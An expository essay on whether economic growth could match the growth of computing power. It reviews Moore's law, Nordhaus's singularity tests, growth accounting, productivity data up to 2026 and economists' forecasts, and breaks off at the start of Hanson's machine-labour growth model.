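# Could the Economy Grow as Fast as Computing Power, and What Would the World Look Like If It Did?

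## The question, and how fast computing grows

Economic growth is the rise in the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. Modern economies have grown slowly and steadily, at around 2% a year for the last 70 years according to Sevilla and Edelman, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that collects data on artificial intelligence. At that pace, output doubles about every 35 years. Computing has grown much faster. For decades, chipmakers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend called Moore's law after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore. The amount of calculation that a dollar buys has grown at least as fast for much of that time.

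Could the whole economy grow as fast as computing power, with output doubling every two years or so? Over twenty years, 2% growth would raise an average income of $50,000 to about $75,000, while doubling every two years would raise it to $51 million. No national economy has ever sustained growth anywhere near that fast, but there is a fairly simple way it could happen. Today a computer mostly helps a person to work, and the number of people grows slowly. If computers and robots could do the work in place of people (machine labour, for short), building more of them would be like adding workers, and an economy can build machines much faster than its population can grow.

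Economists and futurists have asked for almost three decades whether the economy could grow as fast as computing power. Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) added machines that replace workers to a standard growth model and found that steady growth rates "could easily rise by an order of magnitude or more". Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, brought the idea of runaway computing to a wide public in 2005 with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. In 2015, the Yale economist William Nordhaus asked whether economic data showed any sign of such an acceleration in growth, and proposed tests for it. *We Won't be Missed* (2025), by Pascual Restrepo, also at Yale, proves that once computers can do all the work that growth depends on, output grows at the same rate as the economy's total computing.

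### Growth rates and doubling times

When growth is this fast, continuous and annual growth rates differ noticeably. A quantity that grows at a continuous rate *g* multiplies by e^(*gt*) over *t* years, so its doubling time is ln 2 divided by *g*, or 0.693/*g*. At 2% a year, doubling takes 34.7 years. Doubling every two years requires a continuous rate of 34.7% a year, which amounts to a 41% increase from the start of a year to its end because growth compounds during the year.

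At 2% growth, annually compounded and continuous rates are nearly the same, but at computing's growth rates they differ widely. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gives the example of something that doubles in a year, which grows 100% compounded annually but 69.3% in continuous terms. Something that halves in a year falls by 50% compounded annually and by 69.3% in continuous terms. Continuous rates are therefore the same size for a rise and the matching fall, and they can be added together, which makes the arithmetic of computing much easier.

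### What an economy is made of

Real output is what an economy produces, adjusted for price changes. If the value of everything sold rises by 5% and prices rise by 3%, real output has grown by about 2%. Computers are harder to measure because this year's machine is not the same good as last year's. If a new laptop costs the same as last year's but runs twice as fast, and buyers care only about speed, it should count as two old ones.

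Capital means the durable things that people use to produce other things: buildings, machines, computers. Labour is people's work. A production function is a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs, and the most common one, the Cobb–Douglas function, is

*Y* = *A K*^α *L*^(1−α)

where *Y* is output, *K* capital, *L* labour and *A* a number for how productive the economy is overall. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, estimate α at about 0.45 for the United States. Doubling capital alone then multiplies output by 2^0.45, which is 1.37. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output. With competitive markets α is also capital's factor share, the fraction of national income that goes to one input: of each dollar of income, owners of capital receive 45 cents and workers 55.

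The Cobb–Douglas function implicitly assumes that the elasticity of substitution between inputs is exactly 1. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs in use changes when their relative price changes by 1%. For example, an economy might produce one unit of output from one unit of computers and one unit of people, with both equally important. If computers increase a thousandfold (ten doublings, or twenty years at Moore's pace) while the number of people stays the same, an elasticity of 0.5 keeps output just below 2, because the shortage of people limits production. With an elasticity of 1, output reaches about 32, and if computers and people are perfect substitutes, it reaches about 500. Nobody can directly observe this elasticity for machines that don't exist yet.

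### Three things that "computing" can mean

People who say that computing doubles every two years may mean different things. One is the speed of a single processor, the number of operations that one chip performs per second. Another is the computing price, the real cost of one unit of computation. A third is computing capacity, the total computation that the economy can perform per second, which many writers call "compute". Output *tracks* one of these when it grows at about the same rate. Their rates differ widely, so a writer needs to name the measure every time.

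An identity ties price and capacity together. Suppose buyers spend *S* dollars a year on computers at a price of *p* dollars per unit of capacity. They buy *S*/*p* units. The growth rate of a ratio is the growth rate of the top minus that of the bottom, so

growth of capacity bought = growth of spending + rate of price fall.

If purchases have grown steadily for some years and nobody scraps old machines, the installed stock grows as fast as purchases do. If spending is flat and the price of computing falls by 35% a year, capacity eventually doubles every two years. If spending also rises by 35% a year, capacity doubles every year.

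Processor speed does not appear in the identity. A chip that runs twice as fast but costs twice as much provides no more computing per dollar, and two of the slower chips do as well as the fast one whenever the work can be split between them. The speed of a single processor still matters for work that can't be split.

### The record since pencil and paper

Nordhaus assembled the longest record of computing from 253 devices, starting with clerks adding columns by hand. He defines one unit of computer power as the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. He measured adding machines by the time an addition takes, early electronic computers by a formula that also covers memory and input, and recent computers by standard benchmark tests.

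Nordhaus's index links very different tests across a century and a half, so errors could easily build up. To check it, he had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary Dell. On that arithmetic alone, the Dell was 4.7 × 10^11 times as powerful as a person with a pencil. The index gave 4.1 × 10^11, which is close enough to suggest that errors had not built up.

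Nordhaus estimates that computing performance has improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since manual computing, with the range due mainly to his use of several measures. From 1850 to 2006, raw speed rose by a factor of about 2 trillion. The cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion in constant dollars and 73 trillion in hours of labour. The labour cost fell further because an hour's wage bought far more in 2006 than in 1850.

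Almost all of this came after 1944, the year in which Nordhaus statistically estimates that the trend broke. Before the Second World War the best machines were ten to 100 times as fast as a person, and productivity in calculation grew by around 3% a year, which Nordhaus thinks was probably close to the average for the whole economy. From 1945 to 1980 the cost of a computation fell at a continuous rate of 37% a year, halving every 1.9 years. After 1980 the rate was 64% a year, halving the cost every 13 months.

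Speed and price often changed at different rates. Between the 1970s and the 1980s, the speed of the typical machine in his sample grew only 7.9% a year, doubling in almost nine years, while the cost of computing fell by 28.8% a year. The likely reason is that small, cheap personal computers had joined the large ones. The speed of the typical machine alone would therefore have greatly understated progress.

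Estimates of how fast computing gets cheaper depend on what is priced. Over 1990–2004, the US government's price index for computers and peripherals fell by 17.8% a year relative to other prices, halving about every four years. Nordhaus's price of computer power fell by 57.5% a year over 1990–2002, halving every 14 months. The gap arises because the government priced a computer's parts, while Nordhaus priced the work it does. Much of a computer's price also goes on things other than processing power. In late 2005, a Dell that cost $809 contained a processor that sold for $218. The other $591 went on parts such as the hard drive, ports, software and case, which don't get cheaper nearly as fast. Neither estimate is wrong, but the choice between them can make progress in computing look fast or slow.

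### The slowing of Moore's law

Moore noted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a given area of chip had doubled every year. He later lowered his forecast, and people now quote Moore's law with a doubling time of 18 months or two years. Those doubling times correspond to continuously compounded growth rates of 46% and 35% a year.

Ordinary processors no longer speed up as quickly as they once did. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) reproduce microprocessors' annual gains on a standard speed test. Speed rose 52% a year from 1994 to 2003, then 23% until 2011, 12% until 2015 and 4% from 2015 to 2018. Doubling a processor's speed took 20 months at the first rate and would take almost 18 years at the last.

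Thompson and colleagues show a similar slowdown in performance per dollar, with growth falling from 48% a year in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. This series is less trustworthy than the one for speed because it comes from a government price index. Nordhaus found that indexes of this kind fell too slowly in earlier years, and Thompson and colleagues cite work on the difficulty of adjusting chip prices for quality. The speed series doesn't have this problem, and it shows growth falling even further.

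The physical cause is that manufacturers are approaching the scale of atoms, so each further shrinking of the transistor is harder and costs more. Designers have partly got round this by running many processors at once, as supercomputers have long done. The fastest machine in the world in November 2006, IBM's Blue Gene/L, had 131,072 processors. Between 1993 and 2006 the speed of the record holder grew by 87% a year compounded, a higher rate than for the smaller computers in Nordhaus's sample. Graphics processing units, or GPUs, do many simple calculations in parallel on a single chip, and most AI now runs on them or on similar chips. Thompson and colleagues accept that GPUs have kept improving for longer than ordinary processors, but expect them to reach the same limits. They doubt that computing can keep growing exponentially without breakthroughs beyond the shrinking of existing designs.

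### AI chips since 2023

The most recent price data do not yet show the slowdown. Epoch AI divides the computing power of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant dollars. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, this performance per dollar rose 49% a year compounded (40% continuous), doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval for the compounded rate is 36% to 66%.

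Twelve quarters is a short series, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. But a longer comparison gives nearly the same overall rate. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective after nine years, which is also a doubling every 1.7 years. These figures use peak speeds from the makers' specifications, and real workloads run slower.

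Capacity has grown much faster than that. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, in the rush that followed ChatGPT, and there are some signs of further slowing since 2024, though they are not statistically significant. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 and that sellers had shipped the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of that year. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips into H100 equivalents by dividing their peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of the 20 million were running, since a chip takes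 some months to get from the factory into a working data centre.

The identity shows that capacity has grown faster than prices have fallen because spending has grown too. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $120 billion of spending on AI chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, a continuous growth rate of 49%. The average dollar bought 91% more performance in 2025 than in 2024, or 65% in continuous terms. The two rates sum to 114% a year, so the chips sold in 2025 had about 3.1 times the computing power of those sold in 2024. Over the longer run, capacity sold is growing at 92% a year (2.5-fold) and performance per dollar at 40%. Higher spending accounts for the remaining 52 points or so, which is more than half of the growth.

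This is recent. Douglas and Verstyuk tracked the whole US stock of computing capital over time and found that almost all of its growth came from falling prices, while investment rose only modestly.

### How much computing there is

Estimates for the world are much rougher. Restrepo cites a rise in computing capacity from 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second between 1980 and 2007. A thousandfold rise in 27 years is a continuous growth rate of 25.6% a year, or a doubling every 2.7 years. Since both figures are whole powers of ten, the true rise could be anywhere from a hundredfold (doubling every four years) to ten-thousandfold (doubling every two years).

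Restrepo puts present peak capacity at 10^21, which would mean a doubling every 1.8 years since 2007. This capacity estimate is almost certainly too low. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) estimates about 4 × 10^21 for GPUs and Google's own AI chips alone, with a range of 1.4 to 7.8 × 10^21. AI Impacts' older *Global computing capacity*, which the group now marks as out of date, already had 10^21 within its range for the end of 2015. Epoch AI's figures imply that an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so 20 million of them would perform 4 × 10^22. An 8-bit operation handles a quarter as many digits as the 32-bit operations AI Impacts counted. If four of them count as one 32-bit operation, the total is about 10^22.

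If computing capacity has grown ten-thousand-fold since 2007, it has doubled about every 16 months. This rate combines estimates that differ in method and coverage, so it is reliable only to an order of magnitude. Restrepo's theory depends only on capacity continuing to grow, not on its level.

### Why "as fast as computing" has several answers

| What grows | Period | Continuous rate, % a year | Doubling time | Source |
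|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of one processor | 1994–2003 | 42 | 20 months | Thompson and colleagues |
| Speed of one processor | 2015–2018 | 4 | 18 years | Thompson and colleagues |
| Computation per dollar, all computers | 1945–1980 | 37 | 1.9 years | Nordhaus |
| Computation per dollar, all computers | 1980–2006 | 64 | 13 months | Nordhaus |
| Computation per dollar, AI chips | 2023–2025 | 40 | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
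| World computing capacity | 1980–2007 | 26 | 2.7 years | Restrepo |
| Capacity of AI chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 92 | 9 months | Epoch AI |
| Real output, modern economies | last 70 years | 2 | 35 years | Sevilla and Edelman |

Growing "as fast as computing" could mean very different rates, depending on how computing is measured. If the economy matched the latest growth in the speed of a single processor, it would grow by 4% a year, as some poorer countries have done for decades. If it matched growth in the capacity of new AI chips, it would become two and a half times as large every year.

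Part of the spread comes from the choice of unit. The rows on computing all count operations or something close to them, but users want finished work, and the same work takes fewer operations each year. Thompson and colleagues reproduce an estimate that, for language models (the programs behind chatbots), better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in the computing used for training, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find that the price a buyer pays to reach a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming falls five- to tenfold a year, halving every four or five months.

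Counting operations can mislead about hardware too, because a chip is often idle until data arrives. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a measure of how much work by AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks step by step) the world's chips can support, accounting for memory and communication between chips. This measure grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the number of 8-bit operations the chips could perform per second grew 2.6-fold.

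The theories do not all use the same measure either. In Hanson's model, growth follows the price of computing. In Restrepo's, it follows computing capacity, with better algorithms counted as a separate kind of progress. In the present decade, computing per dollar doubles every 1.7 years and capacity doubles every nine months.

The nine-month figure is the less likely of the two to last, because it depends on spending growing by half or more every year. Epoch AI expects total investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product, and spending on that scale cannot keep growing faster than the economy for many more years. If spending stopped growing and chips kept getting cheaper at the recent rate, growth in AI computing capacity would slow towards 40% a year, which is close to doubling every two years.

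## Why output has not followed computing so far

The world's computing capacity has grown roughly ten-millionfold since 1980, while the output of US businesses only tripled between 1987 and 2025. Much of the gap exists because computers account for a few per cent of national income, and an input with a small share of income can add little to total growth, however fast it grows. It is harder to explain why that share has stayed small even though computers are everywhere, and to tell whether it has begun to change.

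### How much an input adds to growth

Growth accounting is the standard way to divide the growth of output among inputs. Take a firm that rents computers. If it wants to make money, it will keep renting more until the last one earns only what it costs, so one extra computer adds output worth its rent, *r*. Adding Δ*C* computers to a stock of *C* then adds *r*Δ*C* to output. Dividing by total output *Y* gives

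growth of output due to computers = (*rC*/*Y*) × (Δ*C*/*C*).

The first bracket is the computers' factor share and the second is their growth rate. The same reasoning applies to other capital and to labour. Any output growth left after adding up the contributions of all the inputs is called total factor productivity, which covers better technology, better organisation and measurement error.

Suppose computers earn 4% of income and their number, adjusted for quality, grows 35% a year. They add 0.04 × 35, or 1.4 percentage points, to annual growth. If nothing else grew, output would double every 50 years. Computers alone could make output double every two years only if they earned practically all of the economy's income.

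Still, 1.4 points would be a lot for one input. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), the output of US private businesses outside farming grew 2.7% a year from 2019 to 2025, so on these assumptions computers would account for half of it. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, raises the possibility in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that inventions like the computer kept growth from slowing below 2%.

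Computers contribute less to growth in the official accounts than in the example. Information-processing equipment and software contributed about 1.3 percentage points of the 2.6% annual growth in capital between 2019 and 2024. Capital has a weight of a little under 40% in these accounts, so the contribution to output growth was about half a percentage point a year, even though the official category includes medical instruments and photocopiers. One reason for the smaller contribution is that official price indexes show computers improving more slowly than counts of operations per dollar do.

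### Why the share stayed small

An input's share of income is its price times its quantity, divided by total income. In growth rates, with prices measured relative to other goods,

growth of share = growth of quantity − rate of price fall − growth of output.

If the quantity of computing grows 37% a year, its price falls 35% and output grows 2%, spending on computing stays constant as a share of output. Computers then add about the same amount to growth every year, so output growth doesn't speed up.

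Falling prices have cancelled almost all of the increase in the quantity of information technology. In Jones's series, information technology's share of US value added (the value of output minus the materials and services bought to make it) has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% since the mid-1980s. Even if the share had risen from the bottom of that range to the top over 40 years, it would have grown only 1% a year.

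Official data give different shares for computing depending on what is counted. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, puts the share of computers alone at about 2% in 2000. For 2002, he adds up all purchases from eleven information-technology industries, including telecommunications and broadcasting, and gets $1,217 billion, or about 11% of GDP. That is much too high for a factor share because it includes parts and services that firms bought to make other things. But even with an 11% share, computing that grew at 35% a year would add less than four percentage points to economic growth.

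Whether computers gain a larger share as they get cheaper depends on the elasticity of substitution between computers and other goods. If one good gets cheaper relative to another at a rate *h* and the elasticity between them is σ, the ratio of the cheaper good's share to the other's grows at (σ − 1)*h*. Nordhaus applies this to the decade after 2000, when official prices of computers fell about 10% a year relative to other goods. An elasticity of 1.25 would have raised computers' share from 2.0% to 2.6%, almost exactly matching the actual change.

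By the same formula, if the elasticity were 1.25 and the price of computers fell 35% a year, computers would go from 4% of spending to half in 36 years. Their share would stay at 4% if the elasticity were 1.

Nordhaus also estimates how readily computers replaced other kinds of capital as computers got cheaper. The elasticity of substitution fell from 1.33 in 1965–89 to 1.05 in 1989–2000 and 0.60 in 2000–15, although for software it was 1.25 in the last period. Because the elasticity for computers was below 1 after 2000, further price cuts in hardware reduced its share of the capital stock. Jones attributes the small share to weak links, which are tasks that are essential to output but that computers don't speed up.

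Nordhaus found that US households also tended to spend a slightly smaller share of their budgets on goods whose relative prices fell, based on 89 categories of consumption from 1929 to 2012. This reduced total growth by only about 0.1% a year. The share spent on telecommunications, internet services and similar goods rose, but he found no consistent sign that demand for them was elastic.

### The productivity paradox

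In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as the productivity paradox. Growth accounting partly explains it, since an input with a 2% or 3% share of income can be in every office and still contribute little to growth.

For a while the paradox seemed to be over. US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew more than 3% a year in the late 1990s, more than double its rate over the previous two decades, and about 3.8% a year from 2001 to 2004. Growth then slowed to 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Nordhaus said Solow's remark was almost as true three decades later.

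One explanation is that growth did speed up but statisticians failed to measure it. If they overlook an improvement in quality, they record too much inflation and too little output.

Statisticians try to account for improvements in computers with a method called hedonic adjustment. They compare many models on sale, estimate how much buyers pay for extra speed or memory, and subtract the value of the improvements from the price of a new machine. The method works only for features they think to include, and US statisticians did not use it for mobile phones as of 2016.

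The gain from cheap phone photographs is easy to leave out of output because nobody pays separately for most of them. Nordhaus reports an estimate that the camera in an iPhone 6 cost about $20, for quality comparable to a separate camera costing $100 to $200. He puts the gain to users from cheap photographs at very roughly $25 billion in 2015, or about a tenth of US consumers' spending on phones, telecommunications and internet access.

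Mismeasurement could hide some growth, but not an economy growing at anything like the pace of computing. Businesses buy 77% of information technology, and most of the improvement missed there is counted elsewhere. If an airline's computers are better than the statistics show, the airline still fills more seats, and the improvement appears as higher productivity in air travel. Errors matter more for the technology consumers buy, which is about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus supposes that official figures understate productivity growth in these goods by 10 percentage points a year, which he considers an upper bound. His text gives the effect on total growth as 0.025% a year, but 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%. The correct figure is about a fifth of the slowdown in productivity growth between 2000–07 and 2007–19, so mismeasurement could matter a little more than he concluded.

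### Kurzweil's forecast, twenty years on

Kurzweil expected computing to raise economic growth long before now. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gives few economic figures, and the best-known projections based on it come from a review, *Kurzweilomics* (2005), by the economist Arnold Kling. Kling assumed that productivity growth would double every decade, as Kurzweil claimed the rate of innovation does. Growth would rise from 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005 to 7% in the decade to 2015 and 14% in the decade to 2025. Output per worker would increase more than sevenfold in 20 years, and average income would go from $35,000 to over $250,000 in constant dollars.

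Official figures imply that output per hour in US businesses rose about 45% over those 20 years. Kurzweil's earlier forecast also proved too high. He wrote in a 2001 essay that the economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, quotes that essay and finds that real GDP grew faster than that in only two years between 2002 and 2024. Those years were 2004, during the housing boom, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

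In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil acknowledged the puzzle and argued that GDP leaves out free digital services. He cited estimates that social media brought US users over $1 trillion of benefits a year while adding about $36 billion in advertising revenue to GDP. The larger figure comes from multiplying hours of use by a wage, which is a generous way to value time spent on social media. Even if it is right, $1 trillion was about 5% of US GDP in 2020. Spread over 15 years, it would have added about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, which fell short of Kling's version of the forecast by more than five points.

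### Nordhaus's test for an acceleration

Kurzweil's forecast got the dates wrong, but that does not rule out a later acceleration in economic growth. Nordhaus tried to identify early signs of one that economists could look for in data they already collect.

In his model, people and information capital together produce a single good, which the economy either consumes or turns into more capital:

*Y* = *F*(*AK*, *L*).

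Here *A* is the effectiveness of capital, which improves at a constant rate *h*. All technical progress takes this form. What happens next depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour:

- Below 1, labour becomes the scarce input. Capital's share of income falls towards zero, and output per person eventually stops growing.
- At exactly 1, with α as capital's share, output grows at a constant rate equal to the growth of labour plus *h*α/(1 − α).
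- Above 1, capital's share rises towards 100%. Output becomes proportional to *AK*, and because output also supplies new capital, its growth rate itself keeps rising.

In the last case, output growth rises past computing's growth rate instead of settling at it. Better computers produce more output, the economy invests some of that output in more computers, and the new ones are better still.

Nordhaus simulated the model with constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year. Growth seems to change little for decades, then rises beyond the top of his chart after about 70 years. He calls growth of more than 20% a year a "Singularity", which the simulation reaches when capital's share of income passes about 80%.

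The wait is long because, at an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital's share to labour's rises with only the fifth root of effective capital per worker. Raising capital's share from 40% to 80% means raising that ratio sixfold, so effective capital per worker must grow by a factor of 6^5, or nearly 7,800. That takes 69 years at 13% a year (10% from better technology and 3% from having more capital), but only 26 years at 35%. The wait therefore depends heavily on how fast capital improves, and the model treats all capital as information capital, when most of it is things like buildings and vehicles that improve far more slowly.

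Nordhaus derived six tests from the model. In the 2017 version the results were:

1. Is the elasticity between capital and labour above 1? Ambiguous. His estimates for 1948–2014 range from 0.66 to 1.12, depending on the statistical method.
2. Is productivity growth rising? No. It peaked in the 1950s.
3. Is capital's share of income rising? Yes, by almost half a point a year since 2000. At that rate it would reach 80% around 2100.
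4. Is capital growing faster and faster relative to output? No.
5. Is information capital a rising share of all capital? Yes, but it would need more than a century to dominate.
6. Is productivity accelerating in industries outside information technology, as it would if the statistics missed large improvements in computers? No.

The first version, Nordhaus (2015), had already concluded that the Singularity was not near. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, the article published in 2021 replaced the tests on elasticity and mismeasurement with tests of whether capital goods are rapidly getting cheaper and whether wage growth is accelerating. Both new tests fail. The tests on capital's share and information capital still pass, but they put the Singularity a century or so away.

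Hanson commented on the 2015 version in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He noted that the data contradicted four of the model's six predictions, and that the best estimates also put the elasticity below 1. He still thought the paper set a good standard, and asked whether anyone could find a simple singularity model that fitted the data better.

Hanson's title is fair, because the model that failed was one in which computers gradually replace labour at a constant elasticity. These tests would give little warning of a sudden change. If machines that could only assist a bookkeeper became able to replace one, the elasticity would jump, and earlier trends would not have predicted it. Nordhaus distinguishes inventions that multiply human work from machines that replace human intelligence. Cutting a plane's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while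 removing the last pilot makes it infinite.

### The tests with data up to 2026

Nordhaus's data mostly end in 2014 or 2015, before AI was a significant part of the economy. Official US statistics now make it possible to update, at least roughly, five of the tests from the various versions of his paper. Most of the new figures below come from the annual productivity accounts and from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December.

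| Measure | Prediction if growth is about to take off | Nordhaus's result | Latest US figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | Growth keeps rising | No | 2.3% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% in 2007–19 |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Yes, slowly | 47.3% in the third quarter of 2026, the highest since 1947 |
| Capital per unit of output | Rises ever faster | No | Fell 0.1% a year in 2019–25, after rising 0.3% a year in 2007–19 |
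| Information capital | Becomes most of the capital stock | Yes, slowly | Information equipment and software made up half of capital's growth in 2019–24 |
| Real wages | Growth keeps rising | No | Up 0.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 |

Productivity growth has recovered from its low, but only to about its average since 1947, which is 2.2% a year. Growth was faster in the boom around 2000. In the third quarter of 2026 productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, but single quarters are noisy, and the gain over the full year was 2.4%. The Foundation for American Innovation fitted a simple statistical model to GDP growth since late 2020 and found that a quarter of GDP growth at a 5% annual rate would be within the ordinary range, while a quarter at 10% would not.

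AI may not explain the recovery. Total factor productivity growth slowed from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025, even as firms adopted AI, and manufacturing productivity has grown just 0.3% a year since 2019. Official data may also undercount hours worked, which would overstate productivity. According to the Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026), the records used to correct employment figures leave out unauthorised immigrants. Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson said in the Financial Times that an AI-driven revival in productivity had begun, but he too wants several more periods of growth before calling it a trend (Fortune, 2026).

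Capital's share is the only measure that has moved quickly. Workers received 53.8% of business output in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), and 52.7% three quarters later. Both were record lows when published. If capital's share kept rising at that pace, about 1.5 points a year, it would reach 80% in the late 2040s, half a century earlier than Nordhaus projected.

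Nordhaus's mechanism cannot explain the recent rise in capital's share. Capital per hour worked grew 2.2% a year from 2019 to 2025. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, this would raise capital's share by only about a tenth of a percentage point a year, a fraction of the recent change. Higher profits are a likelier explanation, since nonfinancial companies' profits per unit of output rose 18.7% in a year. Total hours worked in business rose 0.2% over the same period, which is evidence against another possible cause of such a fast change, AI replacing workers on a large scale.

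Of the tests for an acceleration, capital per unit of output appears to give the strongest evidence against one. The US economy now uses slightly less capital per dollar of output than it did in 2019, whereas the model predicts a sharp rise. The 2025 figures are preliminary and based on six broad types of asset instead of the usual 90, so they may understate the capital added by that year's heavy spending on AI chips.

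That spending also makes the information-capital figures somewhat out of date, because they end in 2024 and world purchases of AI chips grew by more than half in 2025. Up to 2024, software was the stronger part of information capital. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, cites official figures showing that software investment grew 11.1% a year from 2019 to 2024, faster than investment in any other type of asset. The contribution of information-processing equipment to capital growth fell from 0.5 percentage points a year to 0.3.

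### What interest rates imply

Bond prices, unlike productivity statistics, depend on what investors expect. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlin proposed using long-term real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) to test whether investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can demand a higher rate. People who expect AI to kill them also have less reason to save. Either belief should raise real rates. Because rates were low, the three economists concluded that investors expected neither outcome within about 30 years.

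A standard formula makes the size of the effect clear:

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth of consumption,

where γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1% a year and γ equal to 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 35% gives 36%. No government bond market offers investors anything like that. Thirty-year US bonds protected against inflation yielded about 2.5% in 2025.

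But the test can barely detect a small chance of much faster growth. If everyone knew that growth would jump from 2% to 35% in 20 years, a 30-year bond would have to yield 14% a year. By the same formula, the yield would be 5.2% if investors gave the jump even odds and 3.3% if they gave it one chance in ten, which is close to the 3% they would demand if they saw no chance of a jump. Investors value a bond mostly for what it would pay in futures where they are still poor enough to need the money, so its price depends little on futures where everyone is rich. Low real rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think computing-speed growth is likely within a couple of decades, though they may still think it possible, and they may be wrong.

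Nordhaus's equations imply that real interest rates would rise as growth accelerated. Once output is proportional to *AK*, each unit of capital earns a return proportional to *A*, which rises 10% a year. This contradicts his remark, made in passing, that rates would fall to zero, which would reverse this test.

### What forecasters expect now

Forecasters disagree more widely than investors seem to. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), by the economist Tom Cunningham, collects 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. They range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points, but 12 of them are below three. The estimates are not strictly comparable, because some are of productivity and others of output, some cover only Europe, and the two highest appear to be total growth rates rather than additions.

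The lowest estimate, by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, applies growth accounting to AI. He takes 20% of US work tasks as exposed to AI and assumes that firms can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Firms save 27% of labour costs on each automated task. After allowing for costs other than labour, he estimates that total factor productivity rises by about 0.7% over the whole decade. The highest estimates assume that AI reaches a much larger share of tasks. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of 18% a year by assuming that AI can do every task within 20 years. Epoch AI's GATE model projects growth of 30% a year by 2035 on its default settings, although its lead author, Ege Erdil, said he did not expect growth that fast in the United States within ten years.

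In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a large survey, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that most of the disagreement among experts about the long run was about what AI would do to the economy. Cunningham has argued instead that forecasts like the ones above differ mainly because people disagree about AI itself. The researchers could separate the two kinds of disagreement because they asked people to forecast US growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and to say how likely each was.

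*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public from October 2025 to February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year, above the 1.7% to 2.0% in typical government and private projections. Economists who expected growth to stay close to past rates cited slow adoption, an ageing population, policy responses, infrastructure bottlenecks and the record of earlier technologies.

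In the rapid-progress scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Economists still forecast growth of only 3.5% a year, which doubles output every 20 years. Their forecasts for this scenario also vary much more than their main forecasts.

The survey and Cunningham's list are compatible. Published models are based on different assumptions about what AI will be able to do, so their results differ. Economists asked to accept the same assumptions still disagree, because the history of computers as tools is a poor guide to machines that replace workers. An economist who extends that history gets growth of 3% or 4%, while one who treats capable machines as additional workers can get growth many times higher from the same AI.

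## If machines replace workers, growth follows the price of computers

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson's revision of his 1998 paper, contains the simplest growth model with machine workers. The model economy grows about as fast as the real one until machine workers are worth buying. After that, its growth depends mostly on how fast computers get cheaper.

### The model

Output comes from labour, ordinary computers and all other capital:

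*Y* = *A L*^α *K*^β *M*^γ

*M* is ordinary computers, the kind that help people work. *K* is all other capital, in which Hanson includes education and training, and *A* is the general level of technology. The exponent on labour is now α, which was the exponent on capital in the earlier Cobb–Douglas function.

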